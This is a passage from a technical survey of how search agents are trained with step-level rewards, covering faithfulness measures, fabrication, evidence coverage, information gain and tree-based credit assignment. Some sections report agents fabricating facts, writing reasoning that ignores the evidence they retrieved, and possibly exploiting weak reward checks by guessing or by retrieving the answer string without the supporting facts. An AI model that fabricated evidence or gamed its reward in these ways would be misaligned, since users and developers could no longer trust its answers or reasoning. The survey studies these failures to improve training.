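An agent can retrieve the right passage and still ignore it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, the paper that introduces the VERITAS training method, propose three measures of faithfulness, meaning how well each part of a trajectory follows from the part before it:

- *Think-Search* faithfulness is whether a query follows from a need for information in the reasoning just before it. On the Burma question, an agent that wrote that it needed the king's name and then searched for the dynasty's capital would fail.
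- *Information-Think* faithfulness is whether the reasoning after a search makes valid use of the results. Reasoning fails if it ignores the results, contradicts them or adds unsupported claims, such as naming the king's father when no passage does.
- *Think-Answer* faithfulness is whether the last stretch of reasoning supports the final answer. An agent that reasoned its way to Pagan and then answered with another dynasty would fail.

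Zhou and colleagues applied these measures to the released versions of several agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the agents on the first two measures. For the third, they checked whether the answer appeared in the preceding reasoning. The table shows the scores on HotpotQA.

| Agent | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Search | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
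| Search-R1, 7B, with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch, 7B | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| DeSA, 3B | 0.352 | 0.081 | 0.361 | 0.688 |

The 7-billion-parameter agents have similar accuracy but vary widely in faithfulness. Adding a small reward for correct formatting barely changed Search-R1's accuracy but cut its Information-Think score by more than half. Zhou and colleagues read its transcripts and found that the agent often wrote its next query without discussing the search results. It also tended to search until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so its last written thought was often about what to look up next.

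DeSA's scores are the most surprising, because its training rewarded retrieval. Zhou and colleagues group it with agents trained on outcomes, but only its second stage rewarded outcomes. They also conclude that all the agents have high Think-Search faithfulness, but DeSA's scores of 0.256 and 0.361 contradict this. DeSA learned to retrieve passages that contained the answer, but neither of its rewards depended on what it wrote about them.

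However, a low Information-Think score doesn't mean that the agent ignored its evidence, because the score measures the written account, and a model can use evidence without writing about it. The 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine scored 0.242 on HotpotQA, and DeSA scored 0.424. DeSA could hardly have done so well without using the passages. It presumably read them and answered without explaining how they supported the answer. The missing explanation still matters to users who want to check the reasoning and developers who want to find out why the agent failed.

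### How far to trust the judges

To check how well automatic judges agree with a person, one of the VERITAS researchers labeled 100 examples by hand for Information-Think faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model than the one used for the table, agreed with 85 of these labels, and a smaller model that the team had trained to imitate it agreed with 91. Zhou and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). It was 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.82 for the smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed with the human labels less often than the smaller model did.

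The judge errs in perhaps one case in seven, so measurement error could easily explain the difference between Search-R1 (0.564) and ReSearch (0.586), but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between Search-R1 and DeSA (0.160). The checked examples came from Search-R1's trajectories, so the check is less reassuring for an agent such as DeSA that writes in a different style. A single annotator, who was also an author, labeled the examples, so the check can't show how often two independent people would agree. The agreement shows that the judge applies the definition in much the same way as one researcher, but not that the definition is a good one.

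The other two measures also have problems. For Think-Answer faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues also tried a model that predicts whether one text logically supports another. It scored Search-R1 at 0.461 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.774 from the simple text match, and the two methods agreed on 68% of cases. Zhou and colleagues chose the text match because the model often rejected short answers that the reasoning supported, but a text match can also miss answers that the reasoning supports in different words. For Think-Search faithfulness, the judge and the same model agreed on 83% of Search-R1's HotpotQA queries, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13. When almost every query passes, two judges will agree most of the time even if neither can identify the bad queries.

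The judge in *SOAR* agreed with people more often, in 98.5% of 200 cases. Its task was probably easier, since it only had to decide whether the reasoning or the answer relied on the retrieved text. Most cases also had the same label, and always answering "not fabricated" would have been right about 84% of the time for Search-R1.

### When using memory is legitimate

One could reply that an agent does nothing wrong by recalling from training where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. Searching for it would take time and money, and might return something misleading. On this view, "fabrication" is the wrong word for a true fact recalled this way, and Wang and colleagues are wrong to count every answer without a search as a fault.

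The agents rely on memory when it isn't reliable. The fabrication rates from Huang, Tang and colleagues imply that the Search-R1 agent was right in about 23% of the cases with fabricated evidence and about 54% of the others. Question difficulty also confounds this comparison, since an agent is more likely to fall back on memory after a search has failed. Still, readers have good reason to doubt an answer that rests on the agent's memory. In another example, a Search-R1 agent was asked which of two films came out first. It found the release date of one film, made up a date of 1978 for the other and chose the wrong film.

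*SOAR* aims to allow the use of memory while making it visible. Each time the agent sends a query, the software also prompts the model, in a separate context containing only that query, to list what it already knows. The agent then sees the recalled and retrieved facts side by side, labeled internal and external, and must declare which source it is relying on before it answers. An attempt earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.1 for consistency with the declared source. A correct answer from memory can therefore earn the full reward, as long as the agent declares that it used memory.

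With this method, the 3-billion-parameter agent's average exact match was 0.414, compared with 0.372 for Search-R1, and the fabrication rate fell from 16.08% to 4.05%. Part of this fall may come from relabeling. The agent's recalled facts now appear inside the information block, and the judge is instructed to treat anything in that block as evidence. An answer the agent simply remembered could therefore count as fabricated in Search-R1 but grounded in *SOAR*. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the new workflow alone, before Huang, Tang and colleagues added the reward for declaring the right source.

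This relabeling has some value because users can be more cautious with an answer marked "internal" than with one that comes with a passage. But it doesn't make the agent's memory more accurate, and the consistency reward is the same whether the recalled fact is true or false. Only the answer reward depends on the truth, so the agent still has to learn when to rely on its memory from whether its answers are right.

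## How can a search be scored against a known answer or known evidence?

Agents trained on final answers search carelessly at least partly because their reward does not depend on how they search. To reward searching directly, a developer needs a standard for judging each search. The training data often includes one, either the reference answer or the documents that support it.

### Finding the answer string

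The crudest signal is answer match, which pays when the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. DeSA used a version of it in its first training stage. Huang and colleagues define it as a running score for the attempt:

$$\phi_{\text{AM}}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a document retrieved by search } t \text{ or earlier contains the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

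String-matching checks compare normalised text, look for the answer in both the title and the body of each document, and accept alternative names for it. They work with any question set that has an answer key and take almost no compute.

The check can give too much credit or too little. On the Burma question, a passage about any king of the Pagan dynasty would probably pass, even if the agent had not yet identified the right king. The problem is worse for comparison questions. If the question is which of two films came out first, the answer is one of the two titles in the question, so an agent can retrieve the answer string by searching for the titles without finding either release date. But a passage that gives the right fact in unexpected words gets no credit. An agent that finds the monarch and his father but not the dynasty also gets no credit.

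### Counting the facts found

Evidence coverage, or Cov, gives credit for such partial progress. It requires each training question to come with its sub-questions and the passages that answer them. If $V$ is the set of sub-questions, and $c_v(t)$ is 1 when the searches so far have retrieved every passage that sub-question $v$ requires and 0 otherwise, then

$$\phi_{\text{Cov}}(t) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} c_v(t).$$

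Some sub-questions need more than one supporting passage. For example, "Which university did both person A and person B attend?" needs two, and a search that finds only one scores zero.

Coverage with dependencies, or Cov-Dep, uses the same passages but counts a sub-question only if the agent has also covered the sub-questions it depends on. The software starts with an empty set and keeps adding covered sub-questions whose prerequisites are already in the set until it can add no more. The score is the fraction of all sub-questions that end up in the set.

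Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain in which C depends on B and B depends on A. An agent that has found the evidence for A and C scores 2/3 under Cov and 1/3 under Cov-Dep. If it then finds B, it gets credit for both B and C, so it can search out of order, but some of its credit is delayed.

To score individual searches, Huang and colleagues pay only for progress beyond the previous maximum:

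$$e_t = \max\Big(0,\ \phi(t) - \max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big), \qquad \phi(0)=0.$$

The table applies this rule to an attempt with three searches, assuming that the passage for C contains the final answer.

| Search | Evidence retrieved | Answer match | Cov | Cov-Dep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every column adds up to 1, but the columns divide the credit differently among the searches. Cov-Dep gives most of the credit to the search that completed the chain, which gets none under answer match. An agent can't increase its total reward by retrieving the same evidence twice, because the rewards in an attempt always add up to the attempt's highest score.

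Neither coverage rule is clearly better. The argument for Cov-Dep is that an agent that finds a fact before its prerequisites may have been lucky, and can't yet know that the fact is relevant. The argument for Cov is that the passage is in the agent's context either way and will be just as useful once the agent finds the prerequisites. Cov-Dep also assumes that the labelled order is the only sensible route to the answer. In the matched training runs by Huang and colleagues, all three signals improved on a final-answer reward, and which coverage rule did better depended on how the credit entered the update.

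Producing the labels takes the most work, so Huang and colleagues avoided hand-labelling by building questions backwards from the evidence. They took pairs of entities, such as a person and a university, that appear together in a Wikipedia sentence and are linked by a relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They joined these relations into chains and combinations of up to four hops, keeping the source passage for each relation. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, described each starting entity without naming it, and templates supplied the rest of the question. This method takes little work per question, but it produces questions like the Burma one, which few people would think to ask.

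Coverage can also undercount what a search finds, because it is measured against particular labelled passages. Another passage that states the same fact would presumably get no credit. A search also can't reach full coverage if the corpus lacks a supporting document, as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia often does.

### StepSearch: similarity to the reference documents

Coverage gives all-or-nothing credit for each sub-question. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how closely the retrieved documents resemble the reference documents. It represents each document as a TF-IDF vector, a list of word weights in which a word weighs more if it is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. Two documents are similar if their vectors point in similar directions.

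Suppose a question has $n$ reference documents. For reference document $i$, let $c_i^t$ be its highest similarity to any document from search $t$, and let $m_i$ be its highest similarity to anything from earlier searches. The information gain of the search is the average improvement:

$$G^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i^t - m_i,\ 0).$$

The redundancy penalty $P^t$ is the share of search $t$'s documents that earlier searches had already returned, and the step reward is $G^t - P^t$.

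Suppose a question has two reference documents and each search returns three documents. The first search reaches similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to the reference documents, so its reward is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. The second reaches 0.5 and 0.7, which is no improvement on the first reference document and an improvement of 0.6 on the second, so its gain is 0.6/2 = 0.30. But if one of its three documents is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the reward falls to −0.03, even though this search found the missing evidence.

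The gains and the penalty are on different scales. The gains in an attempt add up to at most 1, while the penalty can reach 1 at every search after the first. With four reference documents, a perfect new find is worth at most 0.25, less than the penalty for one repeated document. Some repeats are also hard to avoid. For example, a second query about Naratheinkha's father would probably return the passage on Naratheinkha again. The imbalance matters less than it appears to, because StepSearch trains with Proximal Policy Optimisation, under which a slightly negative step can still be better than expected.

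TF-IDF similarity measures shared vocabulary rather than shared facts, so a passage on the right king can score well without naming his father, and a passage that names the father in different words can score badly.

StepSearch also rewards the wording of queries. For each sub-question, it takes the highest word-level F1 between any of the agent's queries and any of several reference queries, then averages these scores over the sub-questions. The agent receives this score once, at the end, along with the F1 of its answer.

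Wang, Zheng and colleagues built their reference queries from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions are already split into sub-questions. They had GPT-4o fill out the sub-questions and answers and write several search queries for each. They then ran the queries on sources such as Google, Bing and Wikipedia and kept those that returned valid results in at least half of the sources, which left about 60,000. Training used 19,000 questions, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1.

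To isolate the effect of the rewards, they also trained models with the same algorithm and only the F1 of the final answer as the reward. The exact-match scores were:

| Model and reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, answer only | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.181 | 0.328 |
| 7B, answer only | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.198 | 0.432 |
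| 7B, StepSearch | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 |

The smaller model improved a great deal on every set. The larger one improved by ten points on 2WikiMultihopQA but by less than one on HotpotQA, and it answered only about four more Bamboogle questions correctly.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model beat earlier systems by 5.7 to 15.2 points. These margins match a comparison with the version of Search-R1 trained from the raw pretrained model, which is the weaker version at this size. Between the instruction-tuned versions, the margins are 2.7 to 10.4 points. At 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 scored higher on HotpotQA (0.432 against 0.380), one of the datasets it was trained on.

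The ablations, which remove or isolate one part of the reward at a time, do not show clearly which part matters. With the smaller model, the information gain alone did as well as the full method, averaging 0.298 over the four sets against 0.294, while the penalty alone (0.190) barely beat the answer-only reward (0.179). With the larger model, removing the penalty lowered the average from 0.362 to 0.315, slightly worse than removing both step terms (0.324), so the gain did not help without the penalty. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty raises the performance ceiling when combined with the gain, but only the larger model's results fit that well.

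### IGPO: the model's own probability of the right answer

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces IGPO, which scores each step by how much it raises the model's own probability of giving the correct answer. The method needs no labelled evidence.

After each search, the software takes the transcript so far, appends a stock thought that there is now enough information to answer, and then appends the reference answer. The model doesn't write anything. The software only reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, given the tokens before it. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the score after step $t$ is

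$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_j \mid \text{question, steps } 1..t,\ a_{<j})\right),$$

and the reward for the step is $r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$. The exponential of the average log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

The table below uses invented numbers for three searches on a question whose answer is "Pagan dynasty". The third search returns a misleading passage. The final column shows the reward for each step if it were instead the change in the logarithm of $p_t$.

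| After | "Pagan" | "dynasty" | $p_t$ | Reward | Log version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | | |
| Search 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.85 |
| Search 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Search 3 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.29 |

The original method uses the change in probability, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a change in log-probability. The choice makes little difference in this example, but it matters when the model is nearly certain to be wrong. A step that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 0.009 in the original and 2.3 in the log version, while a step from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 and 0.59. The log version therefore gives the largest rewards for progress on questions that the model will still get wrong, which could be useful early in training or could mostly be noise.

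IGPO then normalises all the step and answer rewards from a group of attempts together. As in the step-scored variant from *DeepSeekMath*, a step also gets credit for later steps, but IGPO gives less credit for more distant ones. Groups in which every answer is wrong still provide a training signal, because the searches will nearly always have raised the probability by different amounts.

The method needs only a question, an answer and some extra computation. But it scores a search by how much the search raises the probability that the model being trained gives to the right answer, so the score depends on that model as well as on the search. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 from memory, no search can score more than 0.05. If the model is poor at reading, finding exactly the right passage may not change the probability at all. The score for the same passage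 can also rise or fall as the model is updated during training.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for the second problem. They trained three models with IGPO, using the same format for search calls, and average exact match was 42.87% for Qwen3-8B, 38.13% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29.70% for the raw pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. (Qwen3-8B reached 49.12% with IGPO when it used the format it had learned before.) The raw model could learn the task, since it reached 45.52% when trained with a final-answer reward. They suggest that it follows instructions and uses its context too poorly for its answer probabilities to reflect what a search contributed. That seems plausible, though they did not test it directly.

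IGPO may also reward guessing, because the transcript it scores includes the agent's own thoughts. If the correct answer is "Pagan" and the agent writes "the dynasty is probably Pagan" before a useless search, the probability of "Pagan" will rise and the step will earn a reward. The agent doesn't know which guesses are right, but training would reinforce the correct ones. This would encourage the agent to answer from memory, which step rewards were supposed to discourage.

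Wang, Dai and colleagues tested IGPO on seven question sets, scoring answers by F1. They report that it consistently beat agents trained on outcome rewards, including Search-R1, and earlier step-reward methods, including StepSearch. They also report that it learned more from the same number of samples, especially with smaller models.

IGPO does less well in another team's comparison. In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), its average exact match is 36.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 41.7% with a 7-billion one. That is higher than Search-R1 (32.5% and 38.4%) but slightly lower than GiGPO (37.0% and 42.8%), which compares steps across attempts and needs no reference for them. Zhang and colleagues say that all the baselines share one configuration, but their StepSearch scores are identical to those in the StepSearch paper. They seem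 to have copied at least some of the figures, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

### Three variations on information gain

*Choosing where to explore.* Zhang and colleagues use the same probability mainly to decide which partial attempts to continue. Their method, IGRPO, grows a tree of attempts from each question. At every stage it draws five partial attempts, with replacement, and has the model take one more step from each. The chance of drawing a partial attempt $h$ is proportional to $\exp(\gamma\,\text{val}(h))$, where $\text{val}(h)$ is the average of the current probability of the right answer and the latest gain. A larger $\gamma$ makes the draw favor high-value attempts more strongly. For example, if there are two partial attempts with values of 0.6 and 0.1, the better one has a 62% chance of being picked on each draw when $\gamma$ is 1 and a 92% chance when $\gamma$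 is 5.

Completed attempts then receive an ordinary exact-match reward. The gain is the reward only for attempts that run out of steps to expand before answering.

IGRPO averaged 39.9% with the smaller model and 44.6% with the larger one, the best results in the comparison. Two controls with the smaller model suggest that the choice of branches matters. Drawing partial attempts at random ($\gamma = 0$) gave 35.5%, and adding IGPO's step rewards to random drawing gave 35.8%. Setting $\gamma$ to 5 gave worse results than setting it to 1 on most question sets, probably because the agent explored too few alternatives at the higher value.

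IGRPO's advantage over IGPO shrinks when IGPO gets a similar amount of computation. IGRPO takes 443.3 seconds per training step, about 20% more than IGPO's 368.9. Raising IGPO's group from five attempts to six, which also adds 20% more sampling, lifted its average on the four multi-hop sets from 28.1% to 30.4%, compared with 31.3% for IGRPO. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their sampling procedure converges to a distribution that favors informative attempts, but the proof assumes unlimited draws per stage, while the experiments use five.

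*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) measures the gain as the change in log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, so the measure doesn't shift during training. The frozen model receives only the question and the documents read so far, not the agent's thoughts, so a lucky guess in the reasoning earns no reward. Rewards in this form are much larger, ranging from about −17 to +29, so *CIGPO* normalises them separately from the answer's F1 and gives them a weight that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training.

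The task is easier than search. The agent picks documents from a fixed pool in at most three turns and never writes a query. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with two attempts per question, and compared it with a model trained only on the final answer:

| Training | F1 at step 50 | F1 at step 200 | Badly formatted outputs at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.430 | 0.000 | 100.0% |
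| CIGPO | 0.429 | 0.518 | 12.3% |

The untrained model scored 0.252. In the final-answer run, every attempt eventually broke the required format and received the minimum score of −2. Because the scores were identical, all the advantages were zero and the model could not recover. The zero advantages don't explain why the model reached that point, because at step 50 only 21.1% of its outputs had format errors and there was still plenty of variation to learn from.

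According to Dou, the step rewards help by keeping scores within a group different from each other. Random step rewards would do that too, so the comparison can't show how much the information in the signal contributed. The total gain averaged 4.06 in correct attempts and 2.10 in wrong ones, which is some separate evidence that the signal is informative. Exact match fell from 0.242 at step 100 to 0.150 at step 200 while F1 rose, so later training seems to have produced more answers that were only partly right. Dou limits his claims to this one model, dataset and hardware budget.

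IGPO and CIGPO compare each step with the one before. *IG-Search* (2026) instead compares the model's confidence in the reference answer given the retrieved documents with its confidence given random documents. A search earns credit only if its results help more than random documents would. The method also needs only questions and reference answers, but random documents are easy to beat, so a search that repeats an earlier good one might earn credit again.

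### Finding evidence and using it

All of these signals need a question with a known answer, and coverage and StepSearch also need labelled evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that this limits their method on open-ended tasks, where many answers may be acceptable or no reference exists. Exact references also tie the reward to one expected outcome, so a search that correctly showed that a question rests on a false assumption would earn little from any of these signals.

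Most of these rewards also credit the agent for retrieving evidence, whether or not it uses that evidence. To test the effect, Huang and colleagues ran their best coverage-trained agent and a final-answer agent on the same 1,200 held-out questions. The coverage-trained agent had higher mean coverage (31.97% against 27.51%) with almost the same number of searches per question (2.55 against 2.45). It found no evidence for 551 questions, against 616 for the final-answer agent, and complete evidence for 167, against 142. But among questions with the same coverage, it did not consistently give better answers. The reward seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence but not to use it better. The support for this is indirect, because the two agents reached a given level of coverage on different questions.

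IGPO comes closer to rewarding the use of evidence, since a passage raises the probability of the right answer only if the model can draw on it. But IGPO measures this gain as soon as the results arrive, before the agent has written anything about them. An agent could earn the full gain and then ignore the passage in its next thought, and only the final-answer reward or a lower probability after the next search would penalize it. STAMP comes closer still by rewarding evidence that the agent later cites, but an agent can cite a passage even if its reasoning didn't depend on it.

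## How can a step be scored when its evidence has not been labelled?

Most question sets include answers but no labelled evidence, which rules out computing coverage or StepSearch's similarity scores. Developers can still compute information gain, but it depends on how well the model being trained can read. Researchers have developed two other approaches. One compares attempts that passed through the same point and credits the steps that led to better answers. The other uses a second model to judge each step. Most of these methods still need a reference answer.

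### GiGPO: attempts that reached the same point

GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, adds a comparison between individual steps to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts:

1. The agent makes several attempts at a task (eight in the experiments), all from the same starting point.
2. Each attempt gets an advantage $A^E$ for its total reward, as in GRPO.
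3. The software looks for states that occur more than once, such as the same web page, and groups the actions that the agent took there. A state can recur in different attempts or within one attempt.
4. Each action gets a discounted return, $R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95. An action therefore counts for slightly less the further it is from the reward.
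5. The action's step advantage $A^S$ is its return minus the average return in its group. One version also divides by the group's standard deviation.
6. The two advantages are added, with equal weight in the experiments.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks to the next page of results and never finds the product. The clicks on the second item, the first item and the next page were all made from the same results page, so they form a group.

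Suppose that success is worth 1 and that buying the right item takes one more click after opening it. Opening the wrong item is then three steps from the reward, so its return is 0.95³, or 0.86. Opening the right item has a return of 0.95, and clicking "next page" has a return of 0. The average is 0.60, so the step advantages are +0.25 for the wrong item, +0.35 for the right one and −0.60 for the next page. The order is sensible, but the wrong item gets most of the credit that the right one does, because the agent recovered from its mistake.

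Search agents probably revisit the same state less often than shopping agents. All attempts at a question start from the same point, so GiGPO can always compare their first queries, but GRPO already makes almost the same comparison. Later steps match only if different attempts retrieve the same text. On the Burma question, two attempts might start with similar queries and get the same three passages. If one then looks up Naratheinkha's father and answers correctly, while the other immediately guesses the wrong dynasty, their second steps form a group with advantages of about +0.48 and −0.48.

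The credit a step gets also depends on which states count as the same. In the implementation that *PGPO* (2026) describes, two steps match if the environment shows exactly the same text, even if the agent had learned different things earlier in the two attempts. A better result may therefore come from those earlier steps rather than the matched ones. If no states match, GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO.

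The method works well where states recur. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, more than 65% of states appeared more than once. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5B | WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
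| 7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

GiGPO needs no extra attempts, searches or model calls, and its calculations added about half a second to a training step of 363 seconds. Feng and colleagues put the overhead at under 0.002%, but their timings give about 0.15%. Neither task involves answering questions from retrieved documents, so these gains may not carry over to search agents. GiGPO gained less in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on question answering.

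### Tree-GRPO: branching from a shared start

Tree-GRPO creates shared starting points deliberately. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this procedure:

1. For each question, the agent makes $M$ complete attempts, and each becomes the trunk of a tree.
2. The software picks $N$ steps at random from each tree, excluding final answers.
3. From each chosen step, the agent keeps everything up to that point and writes a new ending.
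4. The software repeats the second and third steps $L$ times, though $L$ is 1 in most of the experiments.

This gives $M(LN+1)$ attempts. A random branch point is on average about halfway through an attempt, so a new ending costs about half as much as a full attempt. With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, the agent produces six attempts for the price of four: two full attempts and four half-price endings. (The budget formula that Ji and colleagues print charges for the new endings of only one tree, but the budgets they list for their experiments fit this calculation.)

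Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two parts, one that compares it with its own tree and one that compares it with all the attempts at the question. Suppose the agent grows two trees on the Burma question. Tree A starts with a1, the query from the original example, which finds passages on Naratheinkha and Narathu. It then branches into a2, a search for Naratheinkha's father, and a2′, a search for Burma's old capitals. Tree B starts with b1, a search for a list of Burmese dynasties, and all three attempts in Tree B fail.

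| Attempt | Path | Reward | Against own tree | Against all six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | a1, a2, answer | 1 | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| A2 | a1, a2′, answer | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| A3 | a1, a2, new answer | 1 | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| B1, B2, B3 | b1, then various | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

*TreeHCA* (2026) explains that a step shared by several attempts receives the sum of their credits. If the attempts are equally long, the search for the father (a2) gets +2.12 from each of two successful attempts, for a total of +4.24. The search for the capitals (a2′) gets −2.12 from the failed attempt. The opening query (a1) is part of all three attempts, so it gets +2.12.

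All the attempts in tree A share a1, so their advantages within that tree cancel out at a1. The agent can learn whether a1 was a good opening only by comparing tree A with tree B, so training needs several trees as well as several branches.

If each attempt has two searches and an answer, and tree B branches at the same points as tree A, these six attempts take 12 steps, including 6 searches. Six separate attempts would take 18 steps, including 12 searches.

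Ji and colleagues built Tree-GRPO on Search-R1's code and compared it with ordinary GRPO at equal budgets. Each attempt could make at most three searches, so a budget of four attempts allowed at most 12 searches per question. The table gives the average exact-match score on the four multi-hop sets for a 3-billion-parameter model, using the best tree shape they tried at each budget in their main comparison.

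| Budget per question | Maximum searches | Separate attempts | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 6 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 attempts | 12 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 attempts | 24 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 attempts | 48 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Trees with a budget of four attempts beat separate attempts with a budget of 16. The gains were smaller for larger models, at 1.4 points for 7 billion parameters and 3.5 points for 14 billion. They were also small on single-hop questions, where one search is usually enough and there are few steps to branch from.

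Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts to learn from. To separate this from the effect of step credit, Ji and colleagues trained on trees with only the all-attempts comparison, which gives no special credit to steps. At a budget of four, this raised the average from 31.8% to 33.8%, and adding the own-tree comparison raised it to 36.8%. So step credit seems to account for three of the five points gained. But about half of that comes from Bamboogle, where step credit raised the score by 6.4 points, or eight questions. On the other three sets, step credit added 1.8 points on average and the extra attempts added 2.6.

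Training only on step credit, which compares attempts within the same tree, collapsed with two trees of three attempts each. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the small number of attempts in each tree. With seven attempts per tree, it worked and reached 34.6%, against 31.4% for separate attempts.

The choice of branch point matters too. When Ji and colleagues let branches start in the middle of a thought or query, the average fell to 22.2%, well below ordinary GRPO. Tree-GRPO branches between steps but picks the step at random. Other methods branch where the model is most uncertain about what to write next. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) argues that a model may be very uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same result and only moderately uncertain between a good action and a bad one, even though branching at the latter point would teach it more. IGRPO, from the previous section, instead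 chooses branches by the probability of the right answer.

### ASCT: trying the alternatives

*ASCT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests every available choice at every decision the agent makes in training, whereas GiGPO can compare only the choices the agent happened to make and Tree-GRPO samples new ones at random points. Testing every choice is possible because the agent picks from fixed sets of options: three ways of forming a query, five retrievers, three or six passages, stopping or searching again, and a few similar choices. A frozen model writes the queries and answers.

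At each decision, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent chooses an option, and the software records the probability that it gave to each one.
2. The software returns to a saved copy of the same point, tries every option at least once, and carries each trial through to a final answer. It runs 12 trials in all.
3. It scores each trial by its utility, which is the F1 of the answer minus a small charge for the words processed. The average utility of the trials that began with option $a$ is $\hat{Q}(a)$.
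4. The chosen option's advantage is $\hat{Q}(a) - \sum_{a'} p(a')\,\hat{Q}(a')$, where $p(a')$ is the agent's probability of choosing option $a'$.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of stopping and a 30% chance of searching again. Trials that stop have an average utility of 0.5, and trials that search again average 0.8. The agent's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, so searching again has an advantage of +0.21 and stopping has an advantage of −0.09. These advantages don't depend on how the agent's own attempt ended. If it searched again and then misread the passage, the decision to search would still get +0.21.

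The trials are used only for scoring, and the agent learns only from its own decisions. In Tree-GRPO, the agent also learns from the words in the extra branches. The closest comparison is VinePPO, an earlier method that runs 12 continuations from each point using the agent's own choices and credits a step with the resulting change in expected utility.

Li, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, three times over, and tested it on 400 others. The results below are averages over three runs, except those for the untrained model. The ASCT row shows the version that also accounts for the cost of each trial.

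| Training | Utility | Answer F1 | Extra tokens for scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.695 | None |
| Final result only | 0.565 | 0.691 | None |
| VinePPO | 0.594 | 0.712 | 388 million |
| ASCT | 0.619 | 0.727 | 193 million |

Training on the final result alone didn't improve the agent, which suggests that the training was too short for such a weak signal. The comparison may favor methods that learn quickly. A simpler version of ASCT, which spread its trials evenly over the options, had about the same utility (0.615), so most of the benefit seems to come from testing the alternatives. The gain over VinePPO partly carried over to 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, where F1 was 0.670 against 0.652. It did not carry over to 100 questions from MuSiQue, where F1 was 0.219 against 0.225.

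Each practice attempt at a question uses about 32,000 extra tokens. At the price per token that Li, Yang and colleagues assume, the trained agent must answer about 360,000 questions before its advantage over an agent trained on final results covers the cost of those tokens.

The scores are also noisy. Li, Yang and colleagues repeated the 12 trials in a check on two questions. With the even-handed version, the sign of an option's credit (positive or negative) matched 80% of the time, compared with 63% for trials without a tree.

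ASCT needs a short list of options and a way to return to an earlier point. An agent that writes its own queries has too many options to try each one. On the live web, returning to an earlier point may also be hard because pages and search results change.

### Asking another model to judge the steps

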